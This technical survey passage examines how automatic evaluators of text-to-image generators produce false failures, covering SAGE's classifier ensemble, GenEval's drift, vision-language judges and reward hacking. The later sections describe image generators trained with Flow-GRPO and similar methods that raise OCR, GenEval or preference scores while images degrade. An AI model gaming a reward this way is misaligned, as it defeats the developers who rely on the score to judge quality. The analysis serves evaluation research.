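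Liu and colleagues don't mention how the search gets a gradient from this classifier. The Canny algorithm ends with a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, which has no useful gradient. Mao and colleagues faced a similar problem with their building blocks and solved it by copying the gradient unchanged across the non-differentiable step. If the gradient doesn't get through, the edge classifier can still reject a false failure, but it can't steer the search away from one.

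### When a sum of scores helps

SAGE's score adds $2P_i-1$ for each classifier, where $P_i$ is the probability it assigns to the object being present. With four classifiers, the total is 4 if they all assign a cat a probability of 1, and −4 if they all assign 0. If the image does contain a cat and one classifier assigns 0 while the others assign 1, the total falls only to 2. It becomes negative only if at least three make that mistake.

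How often that happens depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each classifier confidently misses the cat in 2% of correct pictures. If their mistakes are independent, at least three will miss it in about one picture in 32,000. If all four fail on the same pictures, they will miss it in one picture in 50, and the ensemble is no better than a single classifier.

Classifiers with similar designs and training tend to share their mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying only the random choices made in training, and combined them. The combination misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples aimed at all twelve networks and 87.9% of those aimed at just one.

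The overlap can be much smaller for subtler changes. Szegedy and colleagues used the smallest changes they could find, also on handwritten digits. Examples designed for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a similar network with layers of 200 units 6.6% of the time, and a network with a different structure 2% of the time. But a search that keeps lowering the score can go past the smallest change, so the overlap in SAGE may be closer to what Goodfellow and colleagues found.

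Liu and colleagues found evidence that a standard ViT and a robust one share errors. By searching for noise that produced distorted images, they could make both models highly confident that a chosen object was present in pictures people couldn't make sense of. One such image had a white surface with black spots, which resembles a Dalmatian's coat. These are missed failures, and adding a robust model to the ensemble doesn't remove them if it makes the same mistakes as the standard one. The edge classifier is more likely to make different mistakes because it receives a different version of the picture.

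### The effect of the edge classifier

Adding the edge classifier raised the share of true failures on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 32.5% (13 of 40 searches) to 77.5% (31 of 40). The 95% confidence intervals, about 20 to 48% and 62 to 88%, don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

Without the edge classifier, roughly two out of three reported failures were caused by classifier errors, even though the ensemble already included a detector and a record-setting robust model. The automatic score gives little indication of its own reliability, so people had to look at the images to find these errors.

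The experiment doesn't show that outlines caused the improvement. The edge classifier also made the ensemble larger, and any additional member might have helped. Judging by Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve networks, another ordinary classifier would probably have added little, but replacing the edge classifier with a second standard ViT and repeating the searches would test this directly.

### False failures in the full noise search

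All 512 noise searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 ended in an automatic success, so SSR(A) was 100%. People confirmed 80.7% of these successes, or about 413, and considered the images from the remaining 99 correct. The confirmed share was 74.6% for DeepFloyd and 88.9% for GLIDE. Because SSR(A) was 100% for all three generators, any comparison of their fragility depends entirely on the human ratings.

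These figures measure false failures fairly cleanly. The prompt was only "A photo of a" and an object's name, so people and classifiers had nearly the same task.

The search method also affects the share of false failures. Liu and colleagues tried standard projected gradient descent, which sends the gradient back through the whole denoising process. It succeeded in 64.3% of runs by automatic judgment but only 12.5% by human judgment, so people rejected about four in five of its apparent successes. The paper doesn't specify which classifiers this comparison used. If they were the ones used with SAGE's own search, their scores were far less reliable with projected gradient descent than with SAGE.

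### Failures the score cannot detect

When SAGE searches for prompts, the automatic score instead underestimates the failure rate. For SAGE's successful prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifiers marked 45.4% of images as failures, while people marked 67.5%. The gap was wider for GLIDE.

The main reason is that the score measures only whether the object is present, while people rate the picture against the whole prompt. "A photo of a cat drawing a flower" is the clearest example. The classifiers marked 6% of its images as failures and people marked 95%, so at least 89% were failures that the classifiers missed because they recognised something in the image as a cat. Without "A photo of" in the prompt, the classifiers marked 38% as failures and people marked 97%.

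The prompt's automatically measured failure rate of 6% is below the 10% that SAGE requires for a success, so a fully automatic search would have discarded one of the worst prompts in the paper. Such cases help explain why SAGE's success rate for prompts was higher by human judgment (59.8%) than by automatic judgment (55.3%).

The missing information also affects where the search goes, because the gradient doesn't steer it toward prompts that produce too many cats, or a cat in the wrong position or doing the wrong thing. SAGE finds these errors only when a prompt that causes them also makes the cat disappear from some of the images, so it probably finds far fewer of them than exist.

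Liu and colleagues lowered the success threshold for prompts to 10%. They also tried a symmetry detector, because they had noticed that a generator often produces a highly symmetrical picture of the animal's face when it can't handle a prompt. The detector may catch some additional failures, but a good portrait of a cat can also be symmetrical. Neither change makes the score reflect whether an image shows the right action or number. Checking these details requires an evaluator with more capable components, which can become outdated as generators improve.

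People and classifiers can have similar failure rates without agreeing on which images failed. For the prompt about a cat performing a dance of the Khasi people, the classifiers counted 51% of images as failures and people counted 52%. Out of 100 images, those two groups could have as few as three in common. For "a photo of a cat fighting fish", with rates of 96% and 97%, at least 93 images must be in both. Measuring agreement requires comparing the two judgments image by image, but Liu and colleagues report failure rates rather than how often the judgments match.

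### Why rare failures produce many false alarms

Even an accurate evaluator can be wrong about most of the images it flags if true failures are rare. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images and 50 of them are true failures. An evaluator that detects 90% of true failures and wrongly flags 10% of correct images would flag 45 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 correct images. Only 45 of the 140 flagged images, or 32%, would be true failures.

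The result depends heavily on the generator. Liu and colleagues measured how often three generators, given random noise, produced unrelated images for five fragile object categories. The table applies the same hypothetical evaluator to those rates.

| Generator | Images that fail | Flagged images that are true failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.7% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 9.2% | 48% |
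| GLIDE | 50.5% | 90% |

An evaluator that works well on a weak generator can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a better one. This matters for current generators, which make fewer obvious mistakes than those of 2023.

Optimisation changes the calculation because a search doesn't draw images at random. It moves towards inputs that cause true failures, which raises their share, but also towards correct images that the evaluator wrongly flags, so the 10% false-alarm rate no longer applies. Suppose the search quadruples the number of true failures to 200 in 1,000 images, while the false-alarm rate rises to 80%. The evaluator flags 180 true failures and 640 correct images, so the share of flagged images that are true failures falls from 32% to 22%.

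Whether optimisation helps thus depends on whether true failures or images that fool the classifier are easier to reach. Misleading a weak classifier may take only a small change to a picture, much less than removing a cat from it. In the ablation, the edge classifier made false failures harder to reach, and the share of true failures more than doubled. Training methods that reward a generator for raising an evaluator's score have the same weakness, which leads to reward hacking.

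### How people checked the images

Seven master's and PhD students rated the images for SAGE. They were aged 22 to 28 and came from three institutions, and three of the students were in computer science. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned three raters to each image.

The three raters rarely disagreed strongly. The published variances imply that their highest and lowest scores were exactly two points apart for 23.4% of the images and further apart for only 0.4%. But even a small difference can change the verdict near the pass mark, which is an average of 3 on the five-point scale. An image with scores of 3, 3 and 3 is correct, but would be a failure if one rater had given it a 2. Liu and colleagues don't report how many images were this close to the pass mark, so readers can't tell how much a slightly stricter or more lenient mark would change the failure rates.

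Measuring FGR(H) for all 512 prompt searches on one generator would require people to judge 51,200 images. With three ratings per image, that comes to about 22,000 ratings for each of the seven students. The paper doesn't describe any sampling that would have reduced this number. It also doesn't say whether the raters knew which search method had produced each image, which matters for the comparison between SAGE and the baselines.

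A prompt that raters accept as intelligible can still have two meanings. Liu and colleagues list "a bird running back" as an example of an unusual scene. The phrase could describe a bird returning on foot or a bird playing running back, a position in American football. A picture of a bird in a football helmet would deserve a 5 under the second reading and perhaps a 2 under the first, and the rating wouldn't show which reading the rater used. Asking raters to describe the picture they expect before they see the image would reveal such prompts.

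## GenEval: an evaluator that falls behind the generators it scores

SAGE's classifiers check only whether an object is present. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced an evaluator that also checks numbers, colours and positions. GenEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with an automatic scoring method, but a search could use the same scoring method as its surrogate objective. Many developers adopted it, and researchers have since compared its scores with human judgment on generators from 2022 to 2025. The evaluator did not change over that period, but by the end most of the failures it reported for the strongest generator were false.

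### How GenEval checks an image

GenEval has 553 short prompts of six types: one object, two objects, two to four objects of the same kind, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects with different colours, such as "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave".

GenEval first runs Mask2Former, a detector that outlines each object it finds and was trained on COCO, a set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of everyday object. GenEval accepts a detection if the detector's confidence is above 0.3, but raises this threshold to 0.9 for counting prompts because the detector otherwise reports too many objects. To check a colour, GenEval crops the image to the object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to choose from a list of colour names. To check a position, it compares the centres of the rectangles that enclose the two objects. An image passes only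 if it meets every requirement in the prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, nearly as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (88%). On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time, which implies about 63% agreement on the other 340.

The test covered only two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd. The remaining 400 images were existing web pictures retrieved from a public collection with CLIP. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that the colour check made errors on objects with holes, and that the detector had trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same kind.

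### How an unchanged evaluator loses accuracy

An evaluator's accuracy depends on the images it receives. If the images fall into several types, its overall accuracy is

$$A=\sum_k q_k\,a_k$$

where $a_k$ is its accuracy on type $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of images of that type. The evaluator's weights determine $a_k$, but the generator determines $q_k$. Suppose an evaluator is right about 90% of conventional pictures and 60% of unusual ones. If the share of unusual pictures rises from 10% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 87% to 75%.

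*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of GenEval's detector mislabelling objects. COCO usually shows dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised the table in a picture from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but labelled one from Bagel, a 2025 model, a bench. Bagel also correctly placed a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Most of COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms or people's hands, so the detector probably took a small object high in the picture for a bird.

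Better generators can also expose a faulty rule. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the rectangles around the two objects overlap heavily, so GenEval would probably reject the picture. This error mattered little when generators rarely drew the scene correctly.

### Comparing GenEval with people again

To measure the change, Kamath and colleagues generated images for all 553 prompts with eight generators. For six of the generators, they also produced a second set from longer rewrites of the prompts. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 judgments, and the majority verdict determined each image's label. The annotators answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, so a picture of two dogs could match its prompt even if one dog had two faces.

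The table shows seven of the generators, with the original prompts. The last column follows from the two scores.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Minimum share of GenEval's reported failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 24% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 27% |
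| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 42% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 72% |

GenEval rejected 24.6% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model, while people rejected 6.9%. At least about 72% of GenEval's rejections were therefore false failures (17.7 of the 24.6 percentage points), and the share is higher if GenEval missed any of the images that people rejected. These figures are approximate because the overall score weights the six prompt types equally, regardless of how many prompts each has.

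GenEval also misranks the models. It places Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, but people rated Gemini the best of the seven. Papers often claim progress from gains of 2 or 3 points, which are much smaller than the errors in the table.

### How much of the gap is drift

Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap "benchmark drift" and attribute it to changes in the images generators produce. However, a gap of the same size can appear even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. Suppose an evaluator always rejects 20% of correct images and accepts 20% of wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 images from the weakest and the strongest generator, using the human scores as the truth.

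| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 425 | 931 |
| Wrong images | 575 | 69 |
| False failures | 85 | 186 |
| True failures found | 460 | 55 |
| Share of reported failures that are false | 16% | 77% |
| Score from this calculation | 45.5% | 75.9% |
| GenEval's actual score | 44.8% | 75.4% |

The calculation comes within a point of both actual scores. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the 85 false failures and 115 missed failures almost cancel out, so the overall score looks accurate even though one verdict in five is wrong. Gemini has hardly any true failures for the evaluator to miss, so the false failures lower the score.

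Constant error rates don't fit every generator, though. With them, Qwen-Image would score about 75%, but it actually scores 81.4%. People gave Qwen-Image and Gemini almost the same score, yet their GenEval scores differ by 6 points, so GenEval's error rates must differ between the two. The error rates therefore do drift, though not necessarily with a generator's release date. A large part of the gap probably arises because better generators make more correct images for GenEval to reject.

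Separating the two causes would require the evaluator's error rates for each generator, measured separately on correct and wrong images. The remedy depends on the cause. If the images have changed, training an evaluator on recent ones may restore the old accuracy, but if true failures have become rare, the old accuracy is no longer enough.

### Responses to false failures

Letting an evaluator abstain can reduce false failures. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) turns a prompt into a list of checkable requirements, tests each image against the list, and edits or regenerates the image if it fails. It marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or uncertain, whereas GenEval can only pass or reject an image. EPIC normally keeps working on an image while any requirement is uncertain, because it aims to deliver a correct picture. A failure search could instead count only clear violations and have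 people review the uncertain cases.

GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient. But even if it wrongly accepted half of the faulty images and never rejected a correct one, about two thirds of the rejections (153 of 227) would still be false. That is close to the minimum of 72% for Gemini, which is based on human judgments. The high share is also unsurprising, since EPIC had already tried to remove the faulty images. The audit covered only images that GenEval had rejected, so it did not measure how many faulty images GenEval accepted.

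Some developers no longer treat GenEval as a main test. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports GenEval scores only for reference, because they differ substantially from human preference. It lists a score of 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The remaining 0.11 is small enough that GenEval's own errors could account for most of it.

### Harder prompts and smaller questions

GenEval 2 changes both the prompts and the scoring. Its 800 prompts combine 40 kinds of object, half of them from outside COCO, with colours, materials, patterns, positions, actions and numbers up to seven. Each prompt has between 3 and 10 of these parts, which Kamath and colleagues call atoms. People judged 35.8% of the best generator's images to be correct in every part.

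False failures matter less when true failures are this common. An evaluator that rejects 10% of correct images would produce about 36 false failures in 1,000 images that contain 642 true failures. False failures make up a larger share as generators improve. EPIC raised a small FLUX.2 model's automatic GenEval 2 score from 34.2% to 71.5% only five months after the benchmark came out.

The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, replaces the detector with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that answers one question about each atom. If $P(a_i)$ is the probability that the model gives the expected answer to question $i$, the two versions of the score are

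$$\text{AM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i),\qquad \text{GM}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

AM, the arithmetic mean of the answer probabilities, estimates the fraction of the prompt's parts that are correct. GM, the geometric mean, falls close to zero if any part is clearly wrong. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", Flux.1-dev drew the right objects in the right arrangement but the wrong numbers of both. Five answers had a probability of about 0.99 and two had a probability near zero, so AM was 0.71 and GM was 0.01. A search for prompts that fail in any respect would need something like GM, since this picture is mostly successful by AM.

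### How well vision-language judges agree with people

Soft-TIFA builds on two older methods. TIFA has a language model write questions about the prompt and counts how many the judge answers as expected. VQAScore is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) reports that VQAScore matched human ratings significantly better than CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the image and the prompt.

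Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, Soft-TIFA's GM version reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, VQAScore beat Soft-TIFA by 91.2% to 90.6%, so splitting the prompt into questions doesn't help every judge.

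AUROC measures how well a judge ranks images, regardless of where a tester sets the threshold for failure, so a judge with a high AUROC can still give misleading scores. Soft-TIFA's GM score for Gemini averaged 44.6%, but people found only 31.0% of the images fully correct. Anyone who reads that score as a success rate will overestimate Gemini, whereas GenEval underestimated it.

*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge for generated images. The judge writes yes-or-no questions about the prompt, then lists the objects in the image and their relations, and writes more questions about whether they look right. It rates the answer to each question from 1 to 5, and the final score gives equal weight to prompt match and image quality. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, produced the 250,000 training examples, so the training required no human labels, but the smaller judge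 may have learned the larger model's mistakes.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between several evaluators' scores and human scores on three collections of images. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rank the images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Evaluator | GenEval's original images | GenEval 2 prompts | T2I-CoReBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.07 | | |
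| GenEval | 0.48 | | |
| VQAScore | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| GenEval 2 (Soft-TIFA) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| DynEval-4B | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Even on the images from GenEval's original validation, newer judges agree with human scores more closely than GenEval does. All of them do worse on T2I-CoReBench, whose prompts average 765 characters and often require reasoning. The best judge in the table has a correlation of 0.49 with human scores there, so a search could find many images that it scores wrongly.

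DynEval's lead on the last two collections is less certain than it looks. Marjit and colleagues collected their own human labels for both, with one annotator per image. The GenEval 2 images came from GPT-Image-1.5, NanoBanana, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [dev], and all four also generated images for DynEval's training data, so the GenEval 2 result doesn't show how well DynEval scores images from a generator it wasn't trained on.

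Kamath and colleagues tested this with three judges, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. When each judge answered the single VQAScore question, its agreement with people was high for generators older than itself and lower for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's separate questions reduced the decline. All eight generators came out before the newest judge, so the experiment couldn't measure how quickly that judge's agreement with people will decline.

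### Actions, numbers and things that should be absent

A judge can be accurate on average but poor at assessing one skill. On GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA's results for objects, attributes, numbers and positions broadly matched human judgments. For actions such as "chasing" and "jumping over", people judged 65.0% to be correct, but Soft-TIFA's average score was only 31.4%. A search that used Soft-TIFA to find failures with verbs, which were among SAGE's most striking finds, would therefore return many correct pictures.

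GenEval 2 has no prompts that ask for something to be absent, such as "a street without cars", so its agreement figures don't cover negation. On such prompts, a detector that overlooks a car misses a real failure, instead of reporting a false one as it would if the prompt asked for a car.

The wording of questions may matter too. In the bicycle example, the expected answer to every yes-or-no question is "yes", so a judge that tends to answer "yes" would do well on correct images but miss failures in wrong ones. Testers could measure this tendency by asking about objects that are not in the picture, or by asking about the same detail in two ways that require opposite answers.

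### Evidence from accelerated generators

Changing the generator doesn't always make a judge noticeably worse. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a fast generator replaces a slow one. For example, the fast model may draw cars in different colours than the slow one when the prompt doesn't specify a colour. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, labelled the images. Because labelling errors could create false differences between the generators, people checked its labels for images from both kinds.

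The first check covered 300 images. Among clear cases, the judge named the colour correctly in 93.3% of images from the slow model and in 89.5% and 90.7% of images from two fast ones. The second check covered 1,000 images from six pairs of generators. The judge's accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the four fast models with the largest shifts than on the slow ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Yin and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that the judge's error depends on the source of the image.

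That is a fair reading, but the interval is also consistent with a loss large enough to matter. In their simulation, 5 points of extra error on the fast model's images created a false shift of 0.031. Ten points created a false shift of 0.064, which is larger than the smallest colour shift they measured between two real generators (0.054).

The task was also easier than most failure searches. The judge had to name a main colour or type of background, and these accuracy figures leave out unclear cases. Most of the fast models were older than the judge and were trained to imitate the slow ones, so the two groups' pictures probably differed less than those of generators three years apart. The result is a good reason not to assume drift after every update, but it is weak support for using an old judge on a new family of generators.

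### Checking the evaluator when the target changes

A failure search needs two error rates for its evaluator: $f$, the share of correct images it rejects, and $m$, the share of wrong images it accepts. If $R$ is the share of images that pass, the true success rate is

$$H=\frac{R-m}{1-f-m}$$

If GenEval's false positive and false negative rates are both 20%, Gemini's score of 75.4% corresponds to a true rate of 92.3%, close to the human score of 93.1%. Applying the same error rates to Qwen-Image's score of 81.4% gives 102%, which is impossible. Testers therefore can't correct one generator's score using error rates from another, even one of similar quality.

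Measuring $f$ is fairly easy for a good generator because most of its images are correct. If people find 200 correct images in a random sample and the evaluator rejects 10% of them, the standard error is about 2 points. Measuring $m$ is harder. A generator that fails 7% of the time produces only about 14 true failures in 200 images, so testers need harder prompts or a much larger sample. They also need separate results for each skill they plan to search, because the judge in GenEval 2 would have passed a general check even though it was far too strict about actions.

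Because a search favours images with low scores, people should judge some of the images it returns and some that the evaluator accepted during the search, as well as a random sample.

A second judge can provide an early warning between human checks. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores the same benchmark separately with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, two judges from different model families. If the two disagree more often after an update, people should look at the images. Agreement is less informative because judges can share mistakes, as SAGE's classifiers did.

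A target model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. When Kamath and colleagues gave Flux.1-dev rewritten prompts, its human score rose from 73.1% to 95.3% and its GenEval score from 62.9% to 79.6%. With the original prompts, GenEval's rejections were a moderately useful source of failures, though at least 27% of the rejected images were correct. With the rewritten prompts, at least 77% were correct.

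## Reward hacking: what optimisation does to an image score

GenEval became less reliable as generators changed. An evaluator can also become less reliable because a program is optimising for high or low scores. Failure searches seldom come with enough human ratings to measure this effect, but developers run much the same experiment in reverse when they use an evaluator as a reward model and train a generator to score higher. Often the scores rise while the images get worse, which is called reward hacking.

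### The same errors in both directions

Suppose that an evaluator's score is $S=Q+e$, where $Q$ is the quality people would agree on and $e$ is the evaluator's error. If $Q$ and $e$ are independent and both follow bell curves, the average error among images with score $s$ is

$$E[e\mid S=s]=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If errors are half as large as the differences in quality, a fifth of the distance between a score and the average is error. The fraction is the same above and below the average. Training looks for high scores, where the errors hide faults and cause missed failures. A failure search looks for low scores, where the errors cause false failures.

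In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev to write requested words in its images, using a text-recognition (OCR) program as the reward model. The program's scores were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. One image contained the right words but scored only 0.50 out of 1 because they were so slanted. A search for low scores would have reported that image as a failure. An older training method, Flow-GRPO, produced large, straight letters that scored 1.0, but they dominated the picture and other details from the prompt disappeared.

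The amount of reward hacking in a training run doesn't predict how many false failures a search would return. Training changes the generator's weights, so it can lead to images that the original generator would practically never make, whereas a failure search leaves the weights alone and can only find images the generator already produces. An evaluator may also be much easier to mislead in one direction than in the other. For example, an OCR program gives full marks only if it can read the right words, but a slant or an ornate font may be enough to lower its score.

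Steering is closer to failure search because the weights stay fixed. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a half-finished image $z_t$. During generation, the sampler can use the critic's gradient to change the noise estimate at each step:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)-\eta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}V(z_t,t,y)$$

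$V$ is the predicted reward, $y$ the prompt and $\eta$ the strength of the steering. With a negative $\eta$, the method would steer towards low scores and so search for failures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one steered image scored higher than the best of several unsteered ones. However, the scores came from HPSv2.1, the same reward model whose scores the critic was trained to predict, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the steered images.

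### The best score and the fewest votes

Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes images with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. GDRO also learns from groups of images, but the original generator makes them, 16 per prompt, before training begins.

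Wang and colleagues asked 21 people to compare four versions of FLUX.1-dev on 20 sets of images. For each set, people chose the version with the most accurate text, the best match to the prompt and the best general quality, or declared a tie between the three trained versions.

| Version | OCR score | Most accurate text | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
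| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained longer | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained versions | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The version with the highest OCR score got the fewest votes for quality and for match to the prompt. At the same score of 0.87, GDRO received nearly twice as many votes as Flow-GRPO on both questions, so the score alone isn't enough to judge how much hacking has taken place. GDRO's fixed set of images may have given it fewer chances to exploit the OCR program's errors.

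Wang and colleagues take the many ties on text accuracy as evidence that the trained versions rendered text about equally well, which may be too strong. A difference of 0.08 in the OCR score might show up in only two or three of the 20 sets, and people would still call most sets a tie. The 420 votes on each question all concern the same 20 sets, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if each vote concerned a different set.

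Training on GenEval's score had a similar effect. Flow-GRPO raised the score from 0.62 to 0.89, but the pictures lost their detail and became almost flat drawings. Wang and colleagues show pairs of images, one detailed and one nearly empty, that both earned full marks. These are selected examples, and the 21 raters did not vote on them. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, their images also contained the requested objects but often lacked backgrounds.

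This happens because the surrogate objective ignores detail. A more accurate object detector wouldn't prevent it, since a flat drawing of two trains does contain two trains and GenEval correctly passes it.

### Unrequested people and a drift towards animation

Reward models trained on human preferences cover more of what people care about, but they also pick up biases from their training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that scores latents without decoding them into pictures. They trained it on about 800,000 comparisons of image pairs. On four test collections, its choice matched people's preference 71.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

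They then trained generators to raise its score and tracked PickScore, a separate reward model not used in training. Both scores rose in runs of 150 steps, but PickScore stalled or fell in longer runs with a fast version of Flow-GRPO. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people when the prompt hadn't mentioned any, and it tended towards anime or illustration unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu, Yang and colleagues show examples but no rates, so it isn't clear how common either change was.

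Researchers noticed that one reward model tended to give higher scores to images with people in them. In a failure search, this preference could lower the scores of empty landscapes and streets, so the search might report correct images as failures because nobody is in them. Testers could check for this beforehand by scoring pairs of correct images that differ only in whether a person is present.

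The reward model also tended to give a higher score to an attractive image with a small mismatch than to a plainer one that followed the prompt exactly. A search that used this score to find unfaithful images would therefore miss some of the attractive ones.

### A penalty for leaving the original model

A common safeguard is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. Training then maximises

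$$E[r(x,c)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for image $x$ and prompt $c$, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the trained and original generators, each treated as a probability distribution over images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

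$$\pi^*(x\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

If two images were equally likely before optimisation and one gets a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other with $\beta=0.05$, and about 2.7 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. The ratio is the same whether the extra 0.1 reflects better quality or an error by the reward model. A larger $\beta$ weakens the effect of every difference in reward, including differences that reflect better quality.

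Liang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once runs with and without it had reached similar rewards, their images showed similar hacking. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how soon hacking happens, but give no measurements for this result. Liu, Yang and colleagues likewise report that such penalties delay hacking.

The penalty that delays hacking can also prevent much of the improvement. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO. Without the penalty, PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 and OCR accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. With it, they reached only 21.84 and 0.80. A different penalty strength would have given different results. The researchers found the strength hard to choose, because a strong penalty blocked the training and a weak one allowed hacking.

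GDRO's results are a little more favourable to penalties. When Wang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 6 to 12 on the OCR task, the OCR score and their measure of quality both reached higher levels. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and training collapsed at 4. The right strength depends on the task, and testers can't find it from the optimised score alone.

Failure searches have a similar safeguard when they keep the noise and prompts plausible. But the evaluator can still reject a correct picture made from ordinary noise and an ordinary prompt, as happened in about one in five of SAGE's noise searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

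### Combining several scorers

If $K$ evaluators have errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging four evaluators removes three quarters of the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 15% if the correlation is 0.8. Adding more evaluators cannot reduce the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between evaluators' errors and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of a single evaluator.

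Optimisation makes shared errors more harmful. Averaging the scores of $K$ evaluators divides one evaluator's error by $K$ in the gradient, but does not reduce an error they all share. The optimiser therefore moves towards images that mislead all the evaluators. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so an ensemble of the two may be less varied than it appears.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on its CLIP score alone and tracked three other scorers. The table shows how much each score changed and how often each scorer correctly predicted human preferences on two collections of high-quality images.

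| Scorer | Change after 200 steps | Change after 400 steps | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (optimised) | +3.40% | +7.27% | 60.3% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +6.16% | 87.6% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.78% | 72.9% |
| HP | −0.05% | −4.38% | 88.5% |

ICT, like CLIP, mainly measures how well an image matches its text, and its score rose with CLIP's. HPS and HP, which measure preference, both fell. A tester who used ICT to check the improvement would have seen it confirmed, even though ICT predicts human preferences far better than CLIP does. A second evaluator that makes different errors from the first can be more useful than one with higher average accuracy. The falls in HPS and HP may indicate hacking but don't prove it, because people did not rate the images that were scored.

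A combined score can also hide an imbalance between its parts. When Mao and colleagues (2025) trained on PickScore and OCR together, OCR accuracy reached 0.91, as high as with OCR alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's 21.70. OCR was easier to improve, and the sum rewarded OCR gains as much as PickScore gains. A failure search has the same problem if one evaluator's score is easy to push down. The search could instead minimise the highest score in the ensemble, so that an image counts as a failure only if every evaluator rejects it.

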